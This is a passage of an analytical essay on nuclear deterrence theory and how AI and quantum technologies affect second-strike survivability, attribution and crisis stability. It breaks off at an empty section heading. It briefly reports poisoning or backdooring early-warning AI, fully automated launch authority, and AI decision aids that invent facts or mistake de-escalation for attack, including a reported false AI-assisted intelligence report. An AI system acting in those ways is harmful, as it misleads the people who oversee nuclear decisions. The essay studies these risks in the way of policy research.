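# Deterrence stability under AI and quantum technologies: predictability, visibility and attribution in crises

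## What deterrence requires and where AI and quantum technologies touch it

Deterrence means preventing an action by making the other side expect to lose more than it would gain. States practised it with armies and alliances long before 1945, but nuclear weapons changed its scale because they let a state destroy another's cities within an hour without first defeating its army. The United States and the Soviet Union built their security around the threat of nuclear retaliation in the 1950s, and every nuclear-armed state today relies on some version of that threat.

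Most of the theory dates from a few years around 1960. A small group of analysts, many of them at the RAND Corporation, a California research institute that worked for the US Air Force, tried to establish what makes such a threat succeed or fail. They had bombers, radar and the first ballistic missiles in mind, but artificial intelligence (AI) and quantum technology act on the same conditions they identified.

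### What a threat consists of

In *Deterrence and Perception*, Robert Jervis breaks the expected punishment into the harm the threatened state thinks it would suffer and the probability it assigns to suffering it, which is the threat's credibility. Both are the target's beliefs, so a threat can fail even when the state making it means it and has the weapons to carry it out. In 1941 Japan's leaders had no doubt that the United States would fight after an attack on Pearl Harbor, but many of them underestimated the punishment, expecting a limited war and then a settlement that left Japan in control of East Asia.

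Between nuclear powers, credibility is usually the harder part of deterrence. A state that answers an attack on an ally by destroying the attacker's cities can expect to lose its own, so the attacker has reason to doubt the threat. How governments judge such threats is poorly understood. Jervis, writing in the early 1980s, could not say whether a reputation for firmness belongs to a leader, a regime or a country, or how quickly it fades.

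### A force that can strike second

In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Albert Wohlstetter (1958) argued that deterrence required more than both sides having the bomb, contrary to what most Western commentators thought in the late 1950s. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles, since only a madman would risk ten such explosions. Wohlstetter replied that Rovere had assumed the bombs would reach their targets. He calculated that even if the bombers were kept at ten separate sites in extraordinarily strong shelters, each would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving a Soviet attack.

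On this account, deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. An aggressor who hopes to escape retaliation will target the opponent's nuclear forces and their command rather than its cities, which strategists call a counterforce attack. A planner can learn little about second-strike capability by comparing the two arsenals in peacetime, because it depends on how much of the nuclear force would survive such an attack.

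Wohlstetter set out six hurdles for a retaliatory force. It must operate for years in peacetime at a bearable cost, without accidents or disastrous false alarms. It must survive the attack. Someone must then decide to retaliate and get the order through. The weapons must reach enemy territory, penetrate its defences, and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated. An attacker can study all six hurdles and exploit the one the force is least able to clear. Wohlstetter also warned defenders against taking comfort in their own uncertainty about how many missiles the attacker has or how accurate they are, because the attacker has a much better idea and is not restrained by what the defender doesn't know. Similarly, if a navy secretly developed sensors that could follow an opponent's submarines, the opponent's confidence in those submarines would not protect it.

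*Deterring or Spiralling?* (Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto, 2025), a study from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, lists five ways to secure a second strike. A state can own more weapons than an enemy could destroy at once, hide them, keep them moving, harden their silos, or delegate the authority to fire so that the force can still respond if the capital is destroyed. All five are imperfect; delegation, for example, helps with survival but makes Wohlstetter's peacetime hurdle harder to clear, because looser control raises the risk of an accident. Ballistic missile submarines, which carry long-range nuclear missiles and rely on concealment to survive, combine hiding with movement.

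Larger arsenals can make a military balance more stable. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) imagined a defender that needs 100 surviving missiles to deter, and an attacker whose missiles each have an even chance of destroying one on the ground. To leave the defender with fewer than 100, the attacker must fire just over 200 missiles at a force of 200, more than 800 at a force of 400, and more than 2,400 at a force of 800. A modest secret build-up could therefore overturn the balance at low numbers but would achieve very little at high ones. Schelling thought the model far too simple to justify an arms race.

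People often confuse crisis stability with arms-race stability. Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis gains by striking first or fears that the other will. Arms-race stability means that neither side feels driven to enlarge or replace its forces for fear of falling dangerously behind. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* illustrates arms-race instability with the dreadnought, a new type of battleship that Britain introduced in the 1900s and that set off a naval race with Germany. In Schelling's missile example, the build-up that signals an unstable arms race could make a crisis more stable.

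Few leaders are content with mutual vulnerability. Ellison and colleagues observe that governments, especially the American one, keep seeking damage limitation, which means being able to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before launch and stop the rest with missile defences. Other states find it very hard to tell preparations to limit damage from preparations to strike first.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

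Suppose a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But each may shoot in self-defence because he thinks the other is about to shoot, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined whether suspicion could compound in this way until two rational players went to war.

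His first answer was less alarming than the story. He gave each side a fixed and openly known probability of attacking for no good reason, whether from madness, malice or a mistake, and let both work out whether to attack first. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, falling victim to one −0.5, and simultaneous attack 0. If each side has a 0.2 chance of attacking irrationally, both still do better by waiting, and their fear of each other's fear does not make an attack more likely. If the chance is 0.8 for one side and 0.2 for the other, the side with the 0.2 chance has to attack in self-defence, and its opponent foresees this and attacks too. With these payoffs, neither side chooses to attack if both chances are below 0.5, and both do if either chance is above it.

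Mutual fear can escalate when people or machines respond to it by degrees. A nervous burglar is more likely to fire by accident, the householder sees his nerves and grows nervous too, and a shot becomes more likely although neither has decided to fire. For states, Schelling found the equivalent in the warning system, which can mistake an attacking aircraft for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking aircraft. On a given budget, reducing one error makes the other more likely. Both superpowers had false alarms during the Cold War. A state that grows more afraid will accept weaker evidence of attack, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake and gives its opponent good reason to accept weaker evidence too. Both would be safer if they demanded more proof, but an agreement to do so is hard to police because it depends on how long officers would wait to be sure, which no inspector can observe.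 A threshold in software would be no easier to inspect.

An advantage in going first can also lead to war in another way. Van Evera (2018), in *Military Power and the Causes of War*, distinguishes opportunistic war, in which a state strikes because it expects to win by doing so, from pre-emptive war, in which it strikes because it fears the other side is about to. He counts Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 as pre-emptive. Nuclear theorists have worried mostly about pre-emption, because even a successful nuclear war looks worse than peace.

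### A worked example

Daniel Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, reduced the decision to strike first to a single comparison. Let striking first cost a state L1 for certain. Waiting costs nothing if peace holds, and L2 if the opponent strikes, which happens with probability p. The expected cost of waiting is p × L2, so striking looks better once

p × L2 > L1, or p > L1 / L2.

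Ellsberg called the break-even probability the critical risk. Suppose L2 is 100 and L1 is 60 because many of the opponent's weapons would survive and hit back. The threshold is then 0.6, so striking first makes sense only if a leader thinks the probability of an enemy attack is higher than that. If the state then acquires sensors that find most of the opponent's mobile missiles, fewer weapons survive to retaliate, L1 falls to 20, and the threshold falls to 0.2. A leader who sees a one-in-four chance of enemy attack now has a reason to strike first that did not exist before, even though neither side's intentions have changed.

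Reciprocal fear arises because each side can also do this calculation for the other. Suppose two such states each put the chance that the other simply wants war at 0.1. Each also sees a 0.25 chance that the other, if it does not want war, has become frightened enough to cross its own threshold. Each then estimates the total chance of an attack at 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25, or about 0.33. If their thresholds are 0.6, both states wait, and each can see that the other has good reason to wait, which should lower the 0.25 estimate. If their thresholds are 0.2, the same estimates give both a reason to strike, and the fear grows because each can see that too.

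Sensors on only one side are hardly better, because they give that side an advantage but make its opponent more afraid. If state A can destroy more of state B's forces in a first strike, B loses more by waiting. If, for example, B's L2 rises from 100 to 120, its threshold falls from 0.6 to 0.5. B's estimate of p also rises, because B knows that A's threshold has dropped to 0.2.

Ellsberg's own example was a plan to put intermediate-range missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. They would have added little to American retaliation, since a surprise attack could destroy them, but a good deal to an American first strike. By his reckoning, they would have lowered the critical risk on both sides. Submarines and hardened or mobile missiles raise it. If striking first would leave a state as badly off as waiting to be attacked, L1 equals L2, the critical risk reaches 1, and even certainty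 of an attack gives no reason to strike first. Schelling drew the odd but sound conclusion that a state may gain by visibly reducing its own ability to launch a surprise attack, or by paying for a better warning system on the other side. He compared the two sides to distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on a common vault, and who should buy the other's padlock if he cannot afford one.

The example leaves out a great deal, including the losses a government may suffer by waiting even if no attack comes, such as when it is losing a limited war or facing revolt at home. Ellsberg's fuller version allows for this. If the loss without nuclear war is C, the threshold becomes (L1 − C) / (L2 − C). With C at 10, the thresholds of 0.6 and 0.2 drop to about 0.56 and 0.11, so political strain lowers the threshold most where the loss from striking first is already small.

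In practice, L1 is also never certain. A first strike with an average loss of 20 might bring no loss four times in five and a loss of 100 the fifth time, and leaders may reject that gamble whatever the average. They cannot measure p directly, so their estimate depends on warnings, intelligence reports and their own temperament. They also have more than two choices: they can disperse their forces, wait for better evidence, negotiate or back down. Wars can also begin without any calculation, through an accident or an unauthorised act. Ellsberg listed several of these gaps and claimed only that the scheme helps people ask useful questions. The fall in L1 from 60 to 20 is also an assumption, and whether real sensors could produce it depends on physics and engineering.

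### Risk as a threat

Schelling saw that the danger of a war nobody fully controls can also serve as a threat. If a man in a rowing boat threatens to tip it over and drown both passengers unless the other one rows, she will not believe him. If he starts rocking the boat, she may, because he might tip it over by accident. Schelling called this the threat that leaves something to chance, and he thought it explained much of what Western troops in Europe were for. They might lose a limited war, but such a war would carry some probability of becoming a general one, whatever either government intended. He described the brink of war as a curved slope that gets steeper and more slippery as one goes down, with nobody quite sure of the footing. Brinkmanship means stepping onto that slope while roped to the adversary, so that a fall would take both sides down.

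This partly solves the credibility problem, since nobody has to deliberately choose mutual destruction. But the danger begins before the other side can comply. A driver who speeds up to frighten an armed hitchhiker into throwing away his gun risks a crash as soon as he accelerates. The risk has to be large enough to frighten the hitchhiker but small enough for the driver to accept.

Predictability, meaning how well each side can forecast the other's response and the behaviour of its own systems, therefore strengthens some deterrent threats and weakens others. A promise of certain retaliation works best when the response is plain, but Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance works only while neither side has full control. Software that made behaviour in a crisis perfectly calculable would remove some of the pressure to back down. Erratic software seems much worse, because it would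 add a risk that nobody had chosen or could estimate.

### Deterrence failure and the spiral

States that agree on all of this can still disagree about what to do, because firmness can prevent a war or cause one. *War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988) describes two models. In the World War II model, an aggressor underestimates other states' will to fight, and their concessions encourage the mistake. In the World War I or spiral model, two states that could have settled their differences each mistake the other's defensive measures for hostile ones and respond with threats that confirm the suspicion. The remedy for one problem makes the other worse, but Jervis argues that supporters of the two models disagree less about theory than about what a particular adversary wants.

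He did not think that either war fits its model neatly. Britain and France could not have avoided war with Hitler by understanding him better, though they could have fought it sooner and on better terms. Before 1914 the powers may have judged one another's intentions fairly well. Once the July crisis was severe, the belief that striking first would bring a major advantage made war hard to avoid, but Germany might have chosen a preventive war even without that belief. Rising hostility does not prove that there is a spiral. The United States and Japan exchanged ever harsher measures in the 1930s because their aims in China really were incompatible.

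Jervis thought that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it, partly because leaders with peaceful aims assume that everyone can see them. He cites Richard Perle, later an American assistant secretary of defence, who reasoned that the United States should arm when in doubt about Soviet intentions, because it would need the weapons if the Russians were aggressive and would only have wasted money if they were not. This reasoning leaves out how a frightened but unaggressive Soviet Union might respond. It is easy to make the same omission when assessing a new sensor or a faster command system. Since intentions may never become certain, Jervis wanted states to look for policies that would not fail disastrously if they guessed wrong. He admitted that neither governments nor scholars had made much progress on this.

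### Seeing attacks and seeing forces

Visibility, meaning what a state can observe, supports deterrence when it exposes attacks and weakens it when it exposes retaliatory forces. A state cannot retaliate for an attack it has not noticed, and an aggressor who expects to stay anonymous has little to fear, though theorists disagree about how much certainty a threat of retaliation requires. An enemy who can locate a state's retaliatory forces can hope to destroy them.

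Seeing an attack means detecting it, establishing who carried it out and with what confidence (attribution), and working out what it was for. The victim can misjudge the purpose even when everything else is clear. The *Introduction* to a 2026 roundtable on emerging technologies in the *Texas National Security Review* points to satellites and communication networks that serve both conventional and nuclear forces. A state might attack such a satellite to blind the enemy's conventional army, and the enemy might read the attack as the opening of a nuclear strike. This is inadvertent escalation, in which a deliberate attack has an effect on the opponent that the attacker did not intend or foresee.

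A state that hides its forces must still reveal some facts about them. Submarines deter an opponent only if it knows that they exist and that their missiles work, but it should not know where they are. Schelling noted that this is awkward in practice, because proof that a weapon works may teach the enemy how to counter it. Similarly, arms inspectors need enough access to confirm that a state is keeping an agreement, but not so much that they give its rival a list of targets. He also supported mutual inspection against surprise attack, arguing that each side gains when the other can see that no attack is coming. The same satellite may therefore reassure its owner by showing that the opponent's bombers are idle and threaten the opponent by locating all of its missiles.

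The dilemma is sharpest with submarines. Schelling thought that the US Navy had to look for ways to detect them, if only to learn what the Soviet Union might discover, but that Americans should hope the search failed. Both sides would be safer if neither could find the other's submarines than if both could.

### What AI is, and what it could affect

AI here means software that learns from data to recognise patterns, make predictions or choose actions, without a programmer writing out every rule. It bears most directly on second-strike capability through the analysis of sensor data. Satellites, radars and undersea microphones collect more data than human analysts can examine, and software can search it for traces of a missile truck or a submarine. *Introduction* warns that plentiful sensors, this kind of processing and accurate conventional missiles could together put mobile nuclear forces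 at risk. It adds that an attacker using only conventional weapons might expect the victim to hesitate before a nuclear reply. In the worked example, both effects would lower L1. Military use of AI is already wide and growing, but a combination of technologies able to disarm a nuclear power is still only a prospect.

A decision-support system is software that analyses information and recommends actions to a human who decides. It can affect warning and how well each side understands the other in a crisis. A good system could help leaders find the important information among many reports and recognise false alarms, but a poor one could invent facts, or reason badly about nuclear crises because there have been so few to learn from. Automation bias, which is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, would lead people to act on such errors. *Introduction* describes military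 applications of machine learning as still evolving, and predicts that users will swing between trusting them too little and too much.

Under full automation, the machine acts by itself. Ellison and colleagues mention non-human systems among those that could be given launch authority. Such a system might deter an attack on a country's leaders by guaranteeing retaliation even if they were killed. It would also remove the person who might have doubted a false warning. Analysts discuss handing launch decisions to AI, but no country is currently known to do so.

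Cyber operations are intrusions into computer networks to steal information or to disrupt what the networks control. AI can speed up both the search for weaknesses and their repair. Strategists worry most about intrusions into nuclear command and control, the people, sensors, networks and procedures that warn of attack and carry launch orders. An intruder there could keep a country from clearing Wohlstetter's third hurdle, making and transmitting the decision to retaliate, without damaging any missiles. The US government has acknowledged using cyberweapons in its 2025 strikes on Iranian nuclear facilities and against Venezuela in January 2026, according to *Introduction*. Neither country has nuclear weapons, so these operations show little about whether an intruder could cut a nuclear force off from its leaders.

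### What quantum technology is, and what it could affect

Quantum technologies work by controlling single atoms, electrons or particles of light. The basic unit of information is the qubit, which can be in a mixture of 0 and 1, whereas an ordinary bit must be one or the other. In *Military and Security Dimensions of Quantum Technologies*, a primer from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Krelina (2025) found that the branches of the field are at very different stages of development.

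Quantum sensing uses the quantum states of atoms or light to measure fields, gravity or time. It is among the quantum technologies closest to military use, and armed forces are already testing it for surveillance and for navigation without satellites. It could either help or harm the survival of retaliatory forces. A submarine that can fix its position without a satellite signal has one fewer reason to come near the surface, but similar sensors might help an opponent detect objects under water or underground. Many of these instruments depend on detailed maps of the Earth's magnetic field and gravity, so better maps may benefit a state more than a better device.

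A large enough quantum computer could break the public-key encryption, such as RSA, that protects much of the world's communication and perhaps some of the links and secrets on which nuclear command depends. In July 2025 Krelina judged that quantum computers had not yet conclusively outperformed ordinary ones on any useful problem, and code-breaking needs far larger machines than existed then. But an adversary can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once it has such a machine. Governments are preparing new encryption methods designed to resist quantum attack.

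Quantum communication mostly means quantum key distribution, which sends encryption keys as states of light that an eavesdropper disturbs by measuring them. China and the European Union lead its early deployment, and China has also sent keys by satellite. It is the most clearly stabilizing of these technologies because it could make the links between leaders and their forces harder to tap. But it protects the key only in transit, so an intruder who controls the computer at either end can still read the message.

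## The case that deterrence is losing its foundations

Some writers believe that AI and quantum technology are eliminating the conditions for deterrence. Nayef Al-Rodhan, a philosopher and neuroscientist at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, makes the most sweeping case in *The Uncertain Future of Deterrence* (2026), an essay for the online magazine The Globalist. He thinks deterrence has always depended more on the human brain than on weapons. In his account, people pursue power, profit, pleasure, pride and permanence, which he calls the Neuro P5, and fear of annihilation kept these drives in check during the Cold War. For this to work, leaders had to be able to identify their enemy and have enough time to imagine the consequences. He thinks both conditions are disappearing, along with the human decision-maker who could feel afraid.

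He blames a group of technologies he calls Homo HURAQUS: humanoid robotics, AI superintelligence, "quantum intelligence" and synthetic biology. A quantum computer that broke a state's encryption might let an intruder enter that state's military networks unnoticed, and an engineered disease might pass for a natural one for weeks or months. Autonomous systems could detect, decide and act in milliseconds, so a clash could escalate before any leader knew it had started. He argues that governments will automate anyway because "if an adversary operates at machine speed, hesitation becomes vulnerability".

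Laid out step by step, the argument is:

1. Deterrence works only if the defender can identify an attacker, leaders have time to weigh the consequences, and whoever decides is afraid of destruction.
2. Quantum computing and synthetic biology will hide attacks, or hide who carried them out.
3. AI and robotics will make escalation faster than human thought.
4. Competition will push states to hand decisions to machines, which feel no fear.
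5. So deterrence can no longer prevent conflict as it used to.

Al-Rodhan explains that "undeterrable conflict" means only that the old mechanisms are no longer sufficient, but he also makes the stronger claim that deterrence "cannot function" once its assumptions fail. The weaker claim requires only that some attacks become harder to trace or slower to understand. The stronger claim would require this to be true of nuclear attacks in general, and his examples don't go that far. A salvo of several hundred missiles would have an obvious author, even if a network intrusion or an epidemic might not.

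The claims about hidden attacks, speed and automation are empirical, and depend on whether quantum computers break important codes and whether armed forces delegate decisions to machines. Al-Rodhan offers little evidence on either point beyond deniable operations in Ukraine and around Iran, which he treats as early signs. The opening claim, about what deterrence requires, is largely conceptual, and it overstates the need for time during a crisis. A government that decides in peacetime never to attack a nuclear power, because it fears retaliation, has been deterred, however few minutes a crisis would leave it. The greater danger of speed is that somebody will act on a mistake, such as a false warning, before anyone catches it.

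### Whether a machine has to be afraid

Al-Rodhan considers autonomy the most profound of these changes, because deterrence assumes decision-makers who fear death, and machines do not. But ballistic missiles don't fear death either. Strategists in 1960 aimed their threats at the governments that owned the missiles, so they did not conclude that missiles had made deterrence impossible. Governments still set the goals of their AI systems and decide whether to field them, and their people would still die in a nuclear war. As long as that remains true, a rival's threats can still deter those governments.

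Deterrence can also work without emotion, provided the decision-maker behaves differently when an action would have worse consequences for it. A chess program usually won't take a defended pawn with its queen, though it isn't afraid of losing the queen. Schelling's model reduced the householder and the burglar to sets of payoffs. A machine that gave enough weight to retaliation would hold back too, although whether a particular system could do so reliably in a real crisis is an empirical question. Fear can also make a crisis worse, a point Al-Rodhan mentions only briefly. It restrains a leader who expects war to bring ruin, but it also makes the householder and the burglar shoot.

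Delegated launch is the exception. Once a government has authorized a machine to fire, a new threat or a last-minute offer can change the outcome only if the designers allowed for it. But the people who decide whether to delegate, and those on the other side who decide whether to attack, still stand to lose everything. This is why Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) can argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that automation might make nuclear threats more effective.

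Al-Rodhan himself writes that the danger is less that machines will act independently than that competing humans will deploy machines they cannot control. That worry is serious and does not depend on what machines feel. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a commentary in AI Frontiers, similarly argues that researchers and policymakers fixate on AI launching nuclear weapons and neglect more realistic threats. Most academic pessimists also assume that people will stay in charge, and argue that AI will put those people in a worse position.

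### Hidden attackers and exposed forces

James Johnson's *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2020) is one of the most detailed academic versions of this case. Johnson argues that AI will make nuclear deterrence less stable, and he covers two claims about visibility that people often confuse: that victims will find it harder to tell who is attacking them, and that attackers will find it easier to see the forces that would retaliate.

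Johnson's concern about hidden attackers is mostly with cyber operations against nuclear command and control. An intruder might corrupt the training data of early-warning software, or plant a flaw that makes it fail when the intruder chooses, and the resulting errors could look random. Operators would have minutes to decide whether a warning was genuine, especially in a state that plans to launch on warning, meaning to fire before incoming missiles land. Johnson thinks AI-assisted attacks would be almost impossible to detect and authenticate in that time. He adds that a third party might stage an intrusion to set two nuclear powers against each other.

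He expects machine learning to help armed forces pick out missile launchers in large collections of images and signals. He also expects cheap autonomous sensors to get close enough to follow the launchers. He reports sharp disagreement over whether submarines could be found and followed too.

Bracken (2026), an emeritus professor at Yale, thinks AI can identify and track aircraft carriers, submarines, missiles and groups of leaders by combining satellite images and drone footage with data from hacked phones. In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, he compares this to car insurance. American insurers offer a discount to drivers who install an app that records their phone's location and movements. The insurer learns how fast a customer pulls away from traffic lights, how often he turns left and how he drives after an hour in a pub. Each measurement reveals little on its own, but together they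 form a pattern of behaviour that shows whether the customer or his teenage child is driving.

The analogy explains the method well, but it makes tracking look easier than it is. The driver agreed to carry the tracker, whereas a missile crew can leave its phones behind and vary its routine. Bracken also observes that no technological advantage lasts very long, because rivals copy it or find a counter, and this ought to apply to tracking too.

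Hidden attackers and exposed forces both weaken the threat of retaliation. A state needs better evidence and time to examine it to identify hidden attackers, and it needs concealment to protect exposed forces. In *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Trinkunas and Lin (2026) suggest that a state might feed false data to the surveillance systems hunting its missiles, much as protesters in Hong Kong in 2019 dazzled cameras with handheld lasers. These remedies can conflict. The transparency that Al-Rodhan recommends has the same drawback as Schelling's arms inspections, and false data that hides launchers also corrupts the images that might have reassured an opponent.

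Both claims can be true at once, because tracing an intruder and finding a truck are separate problems. Suppose an attacker would gain 20 from an attack and lose 100 from full retaliation. If the victim can retaliate in full but has only a 40% chance of identifying the attacker, the attacker's expected loss is 40 and the attack is not worthwhile. If the victim is certain who attacked but only 40% of its force survives, the expected loss is again 40, assuming that damage shrinks in proportion to the force. If the victim has both weaknesses, the expected loss is 0.4 × 0.4 × 100, or 16, and the attack is worthwhile.

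The sum overstates the danger in two respects. First, a few surviving warheads could do far more than their share of the damage. Second, the two weaknesses combine only when a single attack both disables the retaliatory force and conceals who launched it. Missiles cannot do both. The attack most likely to do so is an intrusion that cuts a nuclear force off from its leaders.

### Why vulnerability could spread

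In their introduction to the 2026 roundtable in the *Texas National Security Review*, Trinkunas and Lin argue that new technologies weaken stability by giving states reasons to pre-empt, by spreading to more countries and by impairing leaders' judgement. The roundtable's contributors are mostly pessimistic about the short to medium term.

As in Ellsberg's comparison, a state has more incentive to pre-empt if striking first would do it less harm. Trinkunas and Lin add that the threatened state might lower its threshold for using nuclear weapons, adopt launch on warning, plan to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces first, or let field commanders fire if they lose contact with the capital. These measures would also make war by mistake more likely. Johnson thinks that states with insecure forces, such as North Korea, Pakistan or perhaps China, might also automate part of their response.

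The new sensors could weaken deterrence even if they do not work, because a useless sensor might still frighten a government into a hair-trigger posture. Trinkunas and Lin expect states to adopt riskier postures partly because they do not yet know what the technology can do. Johnson makes a similar point about China and Russia, whose strategists tend to read hostile intent into American capabilities and so may be alarmed by even modest progress in locating mobile missiles. Showing that the sensors do not work is therefore not enough to refute the pessimistic case. But this also makes the case hard to test, because almost any rumoured breakthrough would count as destabilising, so the evidence for it has to include changes in what states actually deploy.

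States may also interpret the same act differently. According to Johnson, Chinese analysts would regard an intrusion into their nuclear command network as highly escalatory even if the intruder only wanted information to prevent a future attack. Russian analysts tend to think their network is fairly well isolated. An American planner who learned what was tolerable from Russian reactions could therefore misjudge how China would react.

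Such misjudgements become harder to avoid as more countries acquire the technology. Much of classical deterrence theory deals with two players. With three, a force one state builds to survive an attack by its strongest rival may look to a weaker neighbour like preparation for a first strike. Bracken thinks the danger is structural rather than the result of any one government's policy. He expects the next 15 years to become more dangerous, perhaps unacceptably so, because power is shifting, nuclear weapons have returned to strategic competition among both large and smaller powers, and AI will "unavoidably spill over" into nuclear forces. His examples do not establish that this spillover is unavoidable.

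The war in Ukraine is a partial exception to this pessimistic view. Russia's nuclear arsenal did not deter Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, from using drones and missiles against Russia's Black Sea fleet and oil industry. Trinkunas and Lin note that new technologies have not so far contributed to nuclear escalation in that war, and suggest that Ukraine's success might make other countries less eager to acquire nuclear weapons. A pessimist could answer that Ukraine's success also shows how many states will soon be able to strike deep inside a nuclear power.

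Johnson concludes that existing theories of deterrence, which assume rational human actors, no longer apply, but much of his own argument suggests that they still do. Wohlstetter raised the same worry about vulnerable missiles, and Schelling described the same pressure to strike first. If Johnson is right about the technology, the old theory still explains why the situation is dangerous. He also admits that the discussion is largely speculative, since nobody had yet seen AI influence a real nuclear crisis.

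### Leaders who misjudge

His criticism is stronger on how people and machines make decisions. Classical theorists knew that leaders were not perfectly rational but, according to Trinkunas and Lin, assumed that their departures from rationality were small and random. Behavioural research has since found that these departures are large and systematic, particularly when people are surprised or short of time and rely on mental shortcuts. AI could make this worse by delivering more information faster.

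Machines might add errors of their own. Johnson suggests that a system built to press a tactical advantage could mistake an opponent's attempt to calm a crisis for the prelude to an attack. He cites a RAND wargame in which escalation risk was generally lower when humans made most of the decisions, partly because they had more time to find a way to de-escalate, though he calls the findings tentative.

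Herbert Lin develops the psychological argument further with the psychologist Paul Slovic in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that AI could contribute to a nuclear war without launching a weapon or recommending a strike. Their main concern is psychic numbing, in which people's feelings fail to keep pace with the number of victims.

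Their main evidence is a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants read about a winnable ground war with Iran that a nuclear strike on a major city could end sooner, with no further deaths among American troops. Among those told that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6 percent preferred it to continuing the war. Among those told that it would kill 2 million, support was only four percentage points lower, at 27.6 percent.

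The participants then saw both strikes side by side. Support for the larger one fell to 5.1 percent, so people could grasp the numbers when they had something to compare them with. But support for using a nuclear weapon at all rose to 40 percent, mostly for the smaller strike, which now looked moderate. For this reason, Slovic and Lin worry about a Pentagon review intended to give the president more nuclear options. A decision-support system that drafted more strike options might have the same effect, even if all its casualty estimates were accurate.

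The experiment supports the claim about numbing much better than the claim about AI. It involved no AI, so the link to AI is an inference. It also involved no time pressure, and its participants were members of the public answering a hypothetical question that presidents and their advisers might approach differently. In one of Slovic and Lin's scenarios, software correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official interprets the movement as possible preparation. Improving the software's accuracy would not help in this case, because its detection was already correct.

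In other cases the software does make the error. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN article, describes one from that spring, during the war with Iran. An intelligence report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began planning a response. The report was false, and according to CNN's sources the people who wrote it had used AI. Keating (2026) argues in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that the incident shows the limits of relying on a human in the loop, the widely accepted principle that a person must make the final decision to use deadly force. The episode was a long way from a nuclear launch, and the public account depends on unnamed sources. But people were in charge throughout and were still preparing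 to act against a nuclear-armed state's ship because of a false report.

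## The case that deterrence will hold, and the case that it depends on use

Writers who think deterrence will hold begin with how hard it would be to disarm a nuclear-armed state, which a false intelligence report would not do even if it helped start a war. Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and national security at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed the problem with Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation that runs a podcast. They considered whether AI might let an attacker destroy a rival's nuclear forces all at once, disable its command networks, or stop its missiles in flight. They think deterrence will probably survive, but that AI could still encourage arms races and riskier postures and leave leaders dangerously little time to respond.

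### Why a disarming strike is so hard

A single surviving submarine could do enormous damage. Ellison and colleagues put the warhead of China's JL-3 submarine missile at 250 to 1,000 kilotons, compared with about 15 for the Hiroshima bomb. A submarine carries a dozen or more missiles, so a country that destroyed nine-tenths of an enemy's fleet could still be ruined by retaliation from the rest. In *The Nuclear Seduction*, William Schwartz and Charles Derber argue that the superpowers' arms race mattered little, because neither side had a usable superiority after the Soviet Union acquired a basic arsenal around 1960. Leaders seem to have understood this, but they still occasionally risked nuclear war.

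An attacker would therefore want to destroy everything. Suppose a state has ten submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all ten is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent, so at least one submarine survives about two times in three. If the chance of destroying each submarine is 50 percent, the chance of destroying all ten is about 0.1 percent. To be 95 percent sure of destroying all ten, the attacker would need about a 99.5 percent chance of destroying each one.

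Missile defence has the same problem. If one surviving submarine fires 16 missiles and the defence has a 90 percent chance of stopping each, it has a less than one in five chance of stopping all 16.

Ellsberg's comparison shows when a frightened leader would have reason to strike first. Suppose the leader assigns a harm of 100 to waiting and being struck, and 90 to retaliation from even one submarine. With a 50 percent chance of destroying each submarine, striking first carries an expected harm of about 90, so it makes sense only if the leader puts the probability of an enemy attack above 0.9. With a 90 percent chance, that threshold falls to about 0.59, and with a 99 percent chance, to about 0.09. On these assumptions, a sensor that raised the attacker's chances from 50 to 90 percent would weaken deterrence less than one that raised them from 90 to 99 percent.

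### What the arithmetic assumes

The calculation assumes that one surviving submarine is enough to deter. In Schelling's missile example, the defender needed 100 surviving missiles. If deterrence required three surviving submarines out of ten, an attacker with a 90 percent chance of destroying each one would succeed about 93 percent of the time. How much punishment is enough depends on what leaders are willing to lose, which can't be determined by studying submarines. The attacker's odds also depend on fleet size. Britain and France can each have as few as one submarine on patrol, and the same attacker would then have a 90 percent chance of destroying the entire patrolling force.

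The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that each submarine's risk of detection is independent of the others'. Submarines of the same class make similar noises, leave from the same ports and receive orders over the same networks. A sensor that can follow one can probably follow the others, and one stolen file might reveal where they all patrol.

Suppose an attacker targeting ten submarines has a new sensor with an even chance of working. If it works, the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each submarine, and if it doesn't, a 1 percent chance. Each submarine faces a 50 percent risk overall, but the chance of losing all ten is about 45 percent, compared with 0.1 percent if the risks to each submarine were independent.

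The same dependence also creates a 45 percent chance, in this example, that all ten submarines survive, because whatever defeats the sensor once defeats it every time. A government that did not know whether its sensor worked would be risking the country at roughly even odds. It could find out by secretly following the other side's submarines for a year. The robustness argument therefore relies heavily on the attacker's uncertainty, and, as Wohlstetter warned, the defender may not know how uncertain the attacker is.

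### Hiders adapt, and armed forces are slow

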